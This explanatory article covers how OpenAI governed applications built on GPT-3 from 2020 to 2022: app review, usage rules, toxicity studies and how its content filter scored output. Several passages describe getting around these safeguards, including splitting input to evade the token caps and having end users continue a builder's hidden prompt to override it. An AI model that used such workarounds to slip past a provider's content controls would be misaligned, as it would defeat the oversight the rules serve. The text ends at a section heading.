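# Content Filters and Usage Rules for Applications Built on GPT-3, 2020–2022

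## GPT-3 as a service, and who could control its output

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. The research company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, and on 11 June it began letting outside companies build products on it. The model wrote fluent English on almost any subject, but with little provocation it also wrote abuse, sexual material and falsehoods. From 2020 to 2022, there were four controls on what text reached the public. OpenAI approved applications before launch, published rules on what they could do, and supplied a separate program that rated the model's output. The companies making the applications added their own safeguards as they saw fit. Three products tested these controls: Philosopher AI, which wrote short essays on any question; AI Dungeon, a text adventure game; and Project December, a chatbot service.

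### A model that continued text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens to predict the next token from the text before it. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. A filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60 percent of the training mix, and a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to made up another 22 percent. Books and Wikipedia supplied the rest.

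A model with that training and nothing further is a base model. The text someone sends it is the prompt, and the text it returns is the completion. Take the prompt "To kill a lobster quickly," which is roughly seven tokens. A likely completion is "push the tip of a knife through its head, just behind the eyes." Now let another program read that completion and sort it into "safe" or "violent." Such a program is a classifier. If it picks "violent" here, it has produced a false positive, meaning harmless text that a filter flags as harmful. (Harmless to the reader, at any rate.)

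A base model is not trained to refuse requests. If the prompt is the first half of a racist joke, the most likely continuation is the second half, because similar text in the training data continued that way. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their training objective treated every token as equally important, and they named learning the objective from humans as a promising direction for later work. OpenAI pursued this direction and by 2021 was offering models with extra training to follow instructions (OpenAI, 2021), but builders did not have these models in June 2020.

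Builders could steer GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model would usually continue the pattern. The prompt and completion together could run to 2,048 tokens, which left room for roughly 10 to 100 examples. GPT-3 reproduced prejudices from its training text in the same way. Brown and colleagues tested 388 occupations and found that, for 83 percent of them, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. It also used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often near mentions of Islam than near mentions of other religions.

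### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the model

An API, or application programming interface, lets a company's software send text to the model and get text back, while the model stays on OpenAI's machines. In the post that launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing this over publishing GPT-3. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used a published copy, whereas a small firm could afford to send requests. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse. Nobody could predict what people would build, so it felt "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to release something OpenAI could not take back.

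That last argument grew out of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019, citing the risk of malicious use, and published it that November. VentureBeat recalled in its report on the API launch that some critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, while others had said it hurt scientists who lacked the means to replicate the work. Once the model was out, OpenAI could do little to prevent its use for disinformation. With GPT-3, it could turn customers away or cut them off, and it promised at launch to do so for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns).

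Selling access to GPT-3 made control harder, because each new customer brought in revenue but was also another application to monitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, openly acknowledged the commercial motive in an interview with Vanian (2020), *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, borrowing a line from Walt Disney about making money in order to make more movies. OpenAI started with a small private beta whose testers included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon. By late September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, it had received tens of thousands of requests for access.

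### One request, there and back

Every exchange with a GPT-3 application involved three parties. The provider, OpenAI, trained and hosted the model and sold access to it. The builder made the application. The end user typed into it, usually had no contract with OpenAI, and might not have known whose model the application used. When OpenAI referred to a "user" of the API, it could mean the builder or the end user, depending on context, as its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes in a footnote.

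Imagine a cooking assistant called Galley, which two programmers sell by subscription. A subscriber types, "How do I kill a lobster quickly?"

Some of the decisions that shape the answer were made months earlier. OpenAI alone chose the text and the objective for training the model. It advertised a way for builders to train the model further on their own examples, but that adjusts a finished model. OpenAI also decided whether the two programmers could join the beta and then, after reviewing how risky and open-ended Galley was, whether it could open to the public.

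The subscriber's question about killing a lobster goes first to Galley's server, where the programmers can filter it. If their list of forbidden words includes "kill," Galley returns a canned apology and doesn't send the question to OpenAI. If the question passes, Galley's software inserts it into a hidden prompt, which the programmers wrote in advance and the subscriber never sees. The prompt might begin, "A patient chef answers questions about food and nothing else," and continue with a few sample questions and answers.

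The programmers' text and the subscriber's text went to OpenAI as a single string. A base model had not been trained to treat the programmers' sentence as an order and the subscriber's as a question, so a subscriber who typed "The chef puts down his knife and tells a filthy joke" was adding to the document the programmers had started, and GPT-3 would continue it from there.

The completion then comes back to Galley, where someone can check the output. Control was most divided at this point. OpenAI made a classifier to check completions, but the builder's software had to send each completion to it, read the label and act on it. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI reminded customers that they were "interacting with the raw model," with biased or negative responses left in. In September 2020, Vanian wrote in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* that it was unclear whether coders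 were using the filtering tools at all. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that selling GPT-3 through a gated API was "an effective preventative measure," but the gate controlled who could build and did not screen each completion. OpenAI also listed constraints that could make an application safer, including a human in the loop, limits on length and topic, filtering and active monitoring, but the builder had to install most of these.

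Monitoring came last, after the text had gone out. OpenAI handled the requests from every application and could look for patterns across them, and by March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. But each application's requests came through its builder's account, so OpenAI could tell one Galley subscriber from another only if Galley's programmers sent an identifier with each request. *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, a later OpenAI help page, asks builders to scramble the username or email address first, so that OpenAI can trace abuse without learning who the person is. Galley's programmers could ban an individual subscriber, and OpenAI could shut off Galley altogether.

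What each party could see was just as uneven:

| | Provider | Builder | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Yes | Published summary only | Published summary only |
| Hidden prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input that the builder's check stopped | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completion that the builder withheld | Yes | Yes | No |
| End user's account details | Only what the builder sent | Yes | Yes |
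| Requests from other applications | Yes | No | No |

Developers also had limited say over how OpenAI later used the text. OpenAI used API data to improve its services by default until March 2023, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*.

### What came out of the unfiltered model

The best early evidence that these checks were needed came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the University of Washington. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had shared. They drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, so toxic sentences were far more common in the sample than they are online. They cut each sentence in half, gave the first half as a prompt to five language models, including GPT-3, and generated 25 completions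 of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

The researchers scored the results with Perspective API, a classifier that news sites use to moderate comments. It estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

When the prompt was itself toxic, the chance that GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 was 87 percent. When the prompt was not toxic, the chance was still 50 percent. It is easy to misread that second figure as "half of what GPT-3 wrote was toxic." If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk *p* per completion, and the 25 draws were independent, then

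1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.027,

or a little under 3 completions in 100. Some prompts are riskier than others, and allowing for that pushes the average up, so 2.7 percent is a floor. Is that a lot? For a product, yes. Google researchers who later ran the same kind of test on a model of their own, in *GLaM* (2021), thought that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 was likely to be very problematic for applications.

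GPT-3 probably produced toxic text because its training data contained it. Gehman and colleagues scored the web text used to train GPT-2, an expanded version of which was used to train GPT-3, and found 4.3 percent of its documents toxic. At least 63,000 documents in that dataset had been linked on Reddit forums that Reddit later banned or restricted. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have because it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact.

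The researchers also tested remedies, but only on GPT-2. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords, one of the simplest safeguards, lowered the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 draws from a non-toxic prompt from 48 percent to 43. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23 percent. If GPT-3 behaved the same way, which seems likely but which they did not test, developers could expect little from a word list, and the more effective remedy was further training, which the provider mostly controlled.

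The numbers warrant caution. Perspective matched the researchers' own judgment on about 80 percent of a sample of GPT-2's output. It and similar classifiers also overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, and can wrongly flag a sentence like "I'm a gay man." According to the project's web page, Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the team analyzed only unfiltered completions from GPT-3 and did not use OpenAI's content filter. The figures therefore describe the text that arrived at a builder's server. The study did not measure how much of it reached end users after any checks in between.

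The prompts also did not come from people deliberately trying to get foul output. OpenAI later complained that academic tests often missed the misuse it encountered, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

### Dates

- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI opens the API in private beta.
- **18 September 2020:** OpenAI updates its public answers on the API, which now describe a mandatory review before any application goes live.
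- **22 September 2020:** OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft.
- **18 November 2021:** OpenAI ends the waitlist for the API and updates its content guidelines.
- **3 March 2022:** OpenAI publishes its lessons on language model misuse.
- **10 August 2022:** OpenAI announces new moderation tools, including the Moderation endpoint, the successor to its content filter.
- **9 November 2022:** OpenAI stops requiring builders to register their applications, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*.
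- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

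## OpenAI's app review, from compulsory approval to abolition

OpenAI's first safety policy for developers, announced in June 2020, was to end API access for obviously harmful uses, which it could do only after someone had built a harmful application. By 18 September 2020, when OpenAI updated the questions and answers beneath its launch announcement, the policy also required every application to go through a "production review" by OpenAI's staff before it could go live, meaning before real customers could use it.

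OpenAI listed five questions that its reviewers asked:

1. Does OpenAI currently support this use?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. How does the builder plan to deal with misuse?
5. Who are the end users?

The second question concerned open-ended applications, which let end users generate large amounts of text on any subject from their own prompts. Suppose the two programmers behind Galley, the imaginary cooking assistant, deleted their hidden prompt and passed whatever subscribers typed straight to GPT-3. Subscribers could then use GPT-3 for any purpose, and a spammer whom OpenAI had refused as a customer could subscribe and use it anyway. OpenAI therefore considered open-ended applications especially easy to misuse, whatever the builder intended.

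It named seven kinds of constraint that could make them safer:

- a human in the loop, who checks text before anyone acts on it or publishes it
- restrictions on who can use the application
- processing of the model's output before the end user sees it
- content filtering
- limits on the length of input and output
- active monitoring
- limits on topic

OpenAI did not rank these or say how many would be enough. Galley's hidden prompt already restricted the chef to the subject of food, but a reviewer might well have wanted a stronger safeguard.

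The September text also gave OpenAI broad grounds for revoking a builder's access. The June announcement's examples, such as spam and harassment, were things a builder might do on purpose. OpenAI now also listed applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users," so a well-meaning builder could lose access over its users' actions if it had done too little to prevent them.

### Getting an application approved

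According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter from a 2021 handbook for GPT-3 builders, OpenAI defined a "live" application as any that served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. If a company showed a prototype to six of its own staff without approval, OpenAI could revoke its key (the password that a builder's software sends with each request) immediately and without warning, and could permanently bar the account.

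To share an application with more than five people, a builder had to submit a Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI asked for contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a website and a description of the product in no more than five lines. It also asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the application handled several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate.

OpenAI also asked how many characters an end user could type, not counting any hidden text the builder added around them, and how long a completion could be. Together, these limits are a good indication of how open-ended an application is. The builder also described its customers and the terms of any free trial, and listed its safeguards, for which OpenAI suggested rate limits, filtering, monitoring and a notice that the text was AI-generated. The budget had some bearing on safety too, because OpenAI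 gave each builder a quota of tokens. A million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost about $60.

OpenAI told builders to expect one of three replies within about two business days: an approval, a request for more information or, "in some cases," a refusal.

In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user jkane asked whether reviewers cared if a product was compelling or original. An OpenAI employee answered that the review's main purpose was safety and that a rough summary of the system was enough. The employee added that when OpenAI rejected a request, it tried to give feedback so that the builder could change the product.

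*Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) reproduces OpenAI's broad definition of safety, which covered physical, psychological and social harm and included distress and misinformation among its examples. Almost any program that writes prose could distress or misinform someone. Builders had to read the use case guidelines, which OpenAI renamed usage guidelines in November 2021, for a more practical idea of which applications OpenAI would approve.

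OpenAI sorted applications into roughly three grades: those it almost always approved, those it judged case by case, and those it disallowed. The sample application Tingiris builds in the book fell into the first grade because it could answer questions only from a file of answers the builder supplied. He still warned readers that approval was not guaranteed, because OpenAI evaluated every application individually.

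Approval usually came with conditions. In *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), a progress report published that March, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using the model and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. The company wrote that it reviewed all applications and required safety measures such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or a human in the loop. A rate limit caps how many requests someone can make in a given time, which slows down spammers but hardly affects ordinary users. OpenAI's staff also "red teamed" applications, attacking them to find weaknesses. By late 2022 the company also required builders to send an identifier for each end user.

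### Rules for particular products

OpenAI only "sometimes" approved summarizers, which sound about as harmless as a GPT-3 product could be, and it limited their input to 150 tokens, or about 110 words. Builders also had to run OpenAI's content filter and exclude anything it labelled unsafe. In another forum thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a builder quoted this rule and asked whether the 150 tokens applied to everything an end user submitted or to each request sent to the model. The builder came away thinking that a 600-token text split into four requests might be acceptable, in which case the cap did little to limit how much text someone could submit.

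A participant in jkane's thread suggested another possible workaround. An end user could upload a long text as a document and then use OpenAI's question-answering tool to ask what it said. Nobody in the thread answered the question of whether the document would count as "user input".

A plausible reason to limit a summarizer's input is that a user who can paste in a thousand words could paste in the first half of any text, and GPT-3 might continue it instead of summarizing it.

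Writing tools had tighter limits. OpenAI asked makers of article-writing applications to allow end users about 50 tokens of their own, and it generally refused tools that generated a paragraph or more. It made exceptions for text with such a specific structure that nobody could reuse it as a general article, such as a cover letter, song lyrics or a recipe. (Galley was in luck.)

OpenAI also banned products that wrote very short texts, so length was clearly not its only worry. According to an entry dated 26 February 2021 in its usage policy changelog, the company had "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators." A program that writes thousands of tweets can make it look as if many people are posting. Builders then had to work out where the ban stopped. In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one asked about a tool like Grammarly, which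 suggests changes as people type. Another member thought it would be fine because the end user had to supply the raw material, which was a sensible reading but not a ruling from OpenAI.

Chatbots faced the strictest requirements. According to guidelines quoted in *Safety guidance*, a thread about a planned chatbot named Raven, OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that were not meant as companions and had "extremely strong controls" on topics and responses. A builder had to show, for instance, that the bot could reliably stick to a few named subjects. OpenAI prohibited flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots. A general friendship bot that could talk about anything had to meet the same very high standard as other social chatbots. The chatbot service Project December ran into these restrictions.

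In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish asked whether a builder could say only "AI" without naming whose AI it was. An OpenAI employee said yes, as long as the application did not mislead people into thinking that a human had written the text.

### The Cards Against Humanity case

*AI Against Humanity*, a post by Normand on OpenAI's forum, described a website on which GPT-3 would fill in the blanks in sentences, as players do with cards in the party game Cards Against Humanity. The winning card in that game is often the most offensive one. Normand found GPT-3's results often hilarious but knew that they would offend some people. He asked whether he could make the content filter optional for end users.

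An employee replied that OpenAI would be unlikely to approve the site unless it was "pretty restricted." It would have to exclude all slurs and any jokes that stoked political tensions. Slapstick violence was probably acceptable if it didn't target particular groups. The employee also asked whether GPT-3 would write each card while the end user waited, or whether Normand would generate the cards beforehand and load them onto the site. The second plan had a better chance of approval because Normand could act as the human in the loop and throw out anything unacceptable.

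Normand had at first wanted people to write their own sentences, but he saw that this would lead to a lot of blocked results, so he had already found a way to offer the game's original cards in a list instead. He posted two of GPT-3's answers. One was a joke about a named actress and cocaine, and the other had a job interview ending in sex. OpenAI's content filter had given both a 2, its label for unsafe text, so he would have to block them.

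Normand's prompt had described the game as "for children" and included some tame examples. He suspected, probably correctly, that the name Cards Against Humanity, which was also in the prompt, was making the answers less suitable for children.

The employee wasn't keen on the two jokes, and singled out the one about addiction, but OpenAI didn't refuse. The employee suggested that if Normand wanted to go on, he should write a content policy setting out what he would permit, then send a deck of about 100 cards that followed it. OpenAI would review the deck and decide how comfortable it was with the cards.

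Normand answered that he would "shift gears," and named his next project: a crossword solver.

He did not explain why. The most likely reason is that OpenAI was asking for a fair amount of work on a game that its conditions would spoil. Normand had said that the game was much more fun without filters, though he thought a filtered version "might still be interesting." A hundred approved cards might not have settled the matter either, because he would pick them himself. They would show OpenAI which cards he considered acceptable, but not how often GPT-3 would produce unacceptable ones when it wrote cards live.

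### What builders objected to

Normand at least got an answer before he had put much more work into the project, but other builders learned of OpenAI's limits late. In *What are you building with GPT-3*, a discussion on the founders' site Indie Hackers, one described a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish and had impressed people who saw a demonstration. The application was about 80 percent finished when he read the safety guidelines more closely and found that its descriptions were around four times too long. They were useless at the permitted length. He admitted that he should have checked sooner, but he was also frustrated at depending so heavily on OpenAI, and the team more or less stopped work.

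In that case the builder had missed a rule. A more serious complaint was that OpenAI changed the rules after people had started building. The person who opened *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* said this had happened to their team halfway through development, and called the changes arbitrary. The complaint is believable because the policy changelog has nine entries from 26 February 2021 to 9 November 2022, or about one every eleven weeks. A builder who needed six months to finish a product could therefore expect two or so revisions in that time. Some entries record only tidying up, but others, such as the "detailed case-by-case requirements" of 12 March 2021, could change what a builder had to do.

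OpenAI did give reasons for its chatbot rules. A reply in the same thread quoted the company's documentation, which listed the main risks:

- false information, for example a wrong answer to someone asking whether they are having a medical emergency
- encouragement of racist, sexist or ableist beliefs
- distress to individuals, including encouragement of self-harm, gambling or substance abuse
- incitement to violence
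- physical damage, if someone connects the model to machinery

By holding chatbots to a clear business purpose or another clear use, the reply explained, OpenAI hoped to reduce these risks.

The builder wasn't persuaded. They argued that their chatbot was a character in a game, where a false statement does no harm and violence is part of the story. They also saw nothing on OpenAI's list that justified banning romance, and attributed that ban to fear of bad publicity. The first argument is a good one, at least for factual errors, because a wizard who gets the date of a battle wrong doesn't endanger anyone the way wrong medical advice can. The second is weaker, because a romantic chatbot could cause someone distress, which was on the list, although nobody in the thread pointed this out.

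Another participant described an experience that supported OpenAI's position. Their team had built a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter, and it was good at questions such as what to see in Hawaii. But when they asked whether using a particular racist word was racist, the chatbot said no, and it gave the same answer when they rephrased the question.

Builders also had trouble finding out what the rules were. In the thread about Raven, an OpenAI employee wrote that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case." Two builders objected, quoting documentation that only set a very high bar for them. In the next message, the employee described the bar as high. The difference mattered to anyone deciding whether to spend a year on a chatbot. Raven also sent at least a dozen requests to GPT-3 for every chat message, which seemed hard to fit within rate limits, and its builder decided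 to keep it as a research project for the time being.

jkane had asked OpenAI to publish some successful review requests, and others in that thread liked the idea. One of them could not tell whether a product in a gray area was likely to pass after a look from the reviewers, or highly unlikely to pass without an exceptional defense.

Forum threads overrepresent people with problems, since a developer whose copywriting tool passed review in two days had little reason to post about it. Hundreds of applications did launch.

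### Open sign-up in November 2021

For most of this period, developers had to get off a waitlist before they could try GPT-3. OpenAI abolished the waitlist on 18 November 2021, crediting progress with its safeguards. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start experimenting the same day, but they still needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application at production scale (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021).

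OpenAI updated its written rules the same week. Until then it had mostly regulated types of product, such as summarizers, tweet generators and chatbots. It now added content guidelines that applied to the text from any product. They prohibited nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Some definitions were narrower than the labels suggest. "Violence" meant text that promoted or glorified violence or celebrated suffering, so a murder mystery could be acceptable. "Political" meant attempts to influence the political process or to campaign.

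The prohibition covered builders who knowingly generated such text and those who allowed others "to knowingly generate" it. Builders were therefore answerable for their end users, but the word "knowingly" left some allowance for accidents. For example, if Galley insulted a subscriber who had asked about soup, neither the builder nor the subscriber would have knowingly generated the insult.

OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. As a result, even writers of legal erotica had to use other tools. OpenAI planned to permit some uses in categories like this as its filters improved.

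Peter Welinder of OpenAI told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low." That rate covered only misuse that OpenAI had caught, among builders it had mostly vetted, so people could not infer from it what would happen once anyone could sign up.

### What OpenAI reported in March 2022

The best account of how the rules worked is in the lessons OpenAI published on 3 March 2022. The company had stopped hundreds of "actors", a term it did not define. If all of them were developers, they would be around one percent of the tens of thousands it had at the time. Some may instead have been end users of other people's applications, who were probably far more numerous.

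The kinds of misuse were more surprising than the number of people involved. OpenAI had prepared mainly for the dangers that it and outside researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It particularly feared influence operations, in which a government or other group covertly tries to sway public opinion. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included medical spam and racist roleplay. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. The company admitted that it had been slower to act in some cases because it had no clear policy on the subject.

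In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI reported that maximum output lengths, one of the main conditions it had imposed on builders, "had little effect on policy violations." It had set the limits because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so it saw long text as the threat. It then ran a pilot that let a small number of customers generate longer text, which showed that the limits made little difference. OpenAI came to believe that short texts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it.

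This must have been galling for the developer whose application wrote Polish product descriptions. OpenAI's length limits had made it useless, and by OpenAI's own evidence those limits may have prevented very little. The pilot's results give more support to the ban on tweet generators.

OpenAI did not report how many customers took part in the pilot, how long it ran, or the violation rates with and without the limits. It also picked the customers. Businesses that OpenAI trusts with an experiment are unlikely to be spreading propaganda, and a limit can look unnecessary when its users would have followed the rules anyway. The pilot is therefore good evidence that length caps did little for ordinary, vetted applications, but weaker evidence about what a determined propagandist would have done without them.

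Some conditions had benefits that OpenAI hadn't planned. It had introduced rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, but customers found that the limits also helped them control spending.

### Letting builders launch first

OpenAI loosened the procedure over the rest of 2022. In January it had already simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article tools. In March it reorganized the rules under the heading "App Review," and in June it grouped applications into categories with requirements for each. The larger changes came in the fall:

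| From | What a builder had to do before launch |
|---|---|
| By September 2020 | Get into the private beta, then win approval for the application |
| 18 November 2021 | Sign up, then win approval for the application |
| 25 October 2022 | Submit a form and comply with the rules, with no wait for a reply |
| 9 November 2022 | Comply with the rules |

The App Registration form that went with the October rule was much shorter than the old form. OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. Builders also had to confirm that their product followed the use case policy and sent end-user IDs. In the recording, they could point out any safety features they wanted OpenAI to notice, whereas the old video had to show what happened when someone typed something inappropriate.

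Builders had mixed feelings about the change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled "long delays for the approval" under the old system, which suggests waits longer than two business days. The new process was faster, but another participant worried about spending months on an application and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. They would have liked some kind of approval in principle before launch. The old review had been slow and sometimes vague, but a builder who passed it knew their application was allowed, at least until the next revision.

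Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped requiring even the short form. It wrote in its changelog that it would instead look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

It gave its reasons the following March, when it launched an API for the model behind ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the end of pre-launch review appears in a list of changes that developers had wanted, and OpenAI credits better automated monitoring for making it possible. A spokesperson told the reporter of TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" anyway. The old system had judged an "app idea in concept," the spokesperson said, whereas the new one watched an application's traffic and investigated problems. (TechCrunch wrote as though the change were still to come. By OpenAI's changelog,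 the last compulsory step had ended in November.)

TechCrunch pointed out that automation also lightened the load on OpenAI's reviewers and could let the company accept more applications, at a time when it was under pressure to make money after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. The commercial benefit doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Monitoring covers what people really type, whereas reviewers had only a form and a short video made by someone who wanted to pass. And if much of the misuse was of kinds that OpenAI had failed to predict, no reviewer would have known to ask about it.

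Monitoring, however, has the same weakness as the promise of June 2020, because OpenAI can act only after the text has gone out. Catching a spam campaign on the second day may be good enough, since the damage builds up over thousands of messages, but a chatbot that encourages someone to hurt themselves may do serious harm in the first conversation.

Three weeks after registration ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would talk about almost anything. Some builders had earlier proposed open-ended chatbots of their own.

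### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI never published a rejection rate, and the phrase "overwhelming majority" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent. OpenAI also didn't say how many review requests it received, how many approvals it withdrew or how many applications it caught only after approving them. In March 2022 it said it was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but its statements on ending the review included no such statistics.

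The missing numbers matter because a high approval rate could have opposite explanations. Perhaps most builders had harmless ideas and the review was a formality that wasted everybody's time, or perhaps the rules deterred people with risky ideas from applying. Normand dropped his card game after a few forum messages, the Polish team gave up after reading the guidelines, and Raven's builder decided it was too early to seek approval. None of the three describes submitting a review request. If they never did, neither the approval rate nor a complete set of rejection figures would include them.

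To find out whether the review prevented harm, OpenAI would have needed to compare similar applications with and without it. OpenAI had a good opportunity to approximate this in the fall of 2022, when it dropped the requirement for everyone at once and could have measured violations before and after, but it has not published such a comparison.

### The rules since then

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on products and its rules on content into one set of usage policies. The current version, which took effect on 20 November 2026, has no token limits and no list of approved product types. It prohibits uses such as harassment, fraud, political campaigning and sexual content involving minors. Builders must appropriately involve a licensed professional if a product gives tailored advice that requires a license, and must have human review before a product automates high-stakes actions in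 areas such as housing, credit or medicine.

Ordinary applications still need no approval before launch. OpenAI does require prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, which raise a concern similar to the one about open-ended applications in 2020. It also reviews national security and law enforcement uses. Since December 2025, developers have had to submit their apps for review to be listed in ChatGPT's app directory, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

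For everyone else, OpenAI relies on automated checks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how they work for GPT-5. A classifier sorts requests by risk. If a builder's account repeatedly reaches a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the account's access to the model. Builders can send an identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole account. OpenAI required these identifiers in October 2022 but now only recommends them.

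## OpenAI's output classifiers: the content filter and the Moderation endpoint

While OpenAI was reviewing apps, it required some builders to check GPT-3's output with a classifier it supplied. The first classifier, the content filter, labelled text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe). In August 2022 OpenAI replaced it with the Moderation endpoint, which scores text separately for several kinds of harm. Builders still use a later version of the endpoint.

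### How the content filter chose a label

The content filter was itself a language model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further for one task. The builder's software called it in a second request. Packt's *Testing the content filtering process* shows that this request went to the same kind of address as a request for ordinary text.

Say GPT-3 has just told a Galley subscriber how to kill a lobster. In the code that builders shared in *Content-Filter JS code*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the check runs as follows:

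1. Galley's software wraps the completion. It puts a marker that separates documents in front, and adds a line with two hyphens and then the word "Label:" at the end.
2. It sends this text to the filter and asks for a single token in reply. It also sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that the reply is always the most probable token.
3. The filter continues the text, as any GPT model would. Because of the fine-tuning, the token after "Label:" should be 0, 1 or 2.
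4. Along with that token, OpenAI returns the log-probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens.
5. If the token is 0 or 1, Galley's software accepts it. If it is 2, the software looks at the log-probability first.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and a number closer to zero means a more probable token. To turn a log-probability *x* back into a probability, one computes e^*x*. OpenAI set the cutoff for a 2 at −0.355:

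e^(−0.355) ≈ 0.7012

The software therefore kept a 2 only if its probability was at least about 70.12 percent. Otherwise, it used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. If only one of them was among the ten tokens, it used that one, and if neither was, it kept the 2. It also treated any answer other than 0, 1 or 2 as a 2.

The fallback could label a text safe even when the filter gave it a higher probability of being unsafe. For example, if the filter gave a text 67 percent for 2 (unsafe), 18 percent for 0 (safe) and 15 percent for 1, the final label was 0.

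### The animal names

A builder named Osho ran into the cutoff from the other side. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, Osho described asking GPT-3 for nouns related to animals. The result was a numbered list that began with bee, mouse and duck and trailed off into a muddled remark about Japanese. The filter returned a 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437253:

e^(−0.35437) ≈ 0.7016

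That is a probability of 70.16 percent, just above the cutoff of 70.12 percent, so the label stayed at 2 and the list of animals counted as unsafe. At a log-probability of −0.40, or 67.03 percent, the software would have chosen 0 or 1 instead. Nobody in the thread explained the label. It may have been because some of the animals, such as pig, cow and cockroach, are also insults for people.

The first person to reply got the cutoff backwards and told Osho that the text was "good to go" because only a score below −0.355 meant trouble. OpenAI's instructions were to "accept this outcome" if the score was above the cutoff, and Osho asked whether that meant accepting the label, which it did, or accepting the text. Another user eventually converted the scores to percentages and pointed out that a score closer to zero meant a higher chance that the text was unsafe. A builder who followed the first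 reply would have published the texts the filter rated most likely to be unsafe and held back the doubtful ones.

### What OpenAI left to the builder

OpenAI's documentation had sample code only in Python, so builders who worked in JavaScript translated it themselves. One version in the JavaScript thread returned only yes or no, so it did not distinguish safe text from sensitive text. Another had a bug in its fallback that made it choose 1 whenever both 0 and 1 were available. It also returned 404 as the label if the request to the filter failed, so an application that blocked only 2s would have shown the unchecked text to the end user.

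The filter only labelled text, and the builder decided whether to hide the completion, ask GPT-3 for another, show a warning or do nothing. The right response to a label of 1 was especially unclear. The documentation told builders to accept a 0 or 1 as the filter's outcome, but when one builder asked whether that meant carrying on as normal or handling the text in some special way, nobody answered.

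Builders also had to accept false positives. In *How does the content filter work?*, a forum user asked whether the filter relied on a blacklist, sentiment analysis, users' feedback or human reviewers. The reply did not answer, but it disclosed that OpenAI had built the filter to "err on the side of caution." The 70 percent cutoff made the filter less cautious because it discarded some 2s, so the caution presumably came from the training.

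The label 2 also didn't show why text had been flagged. For example, a builder who objected to drug jokes but not to sexual ones could not have used the labels to distinguish Normand's two cards. Some builders wrote their own filters, as Latitude did for AI Dungeon.

### The Moderation endpoint and its categories

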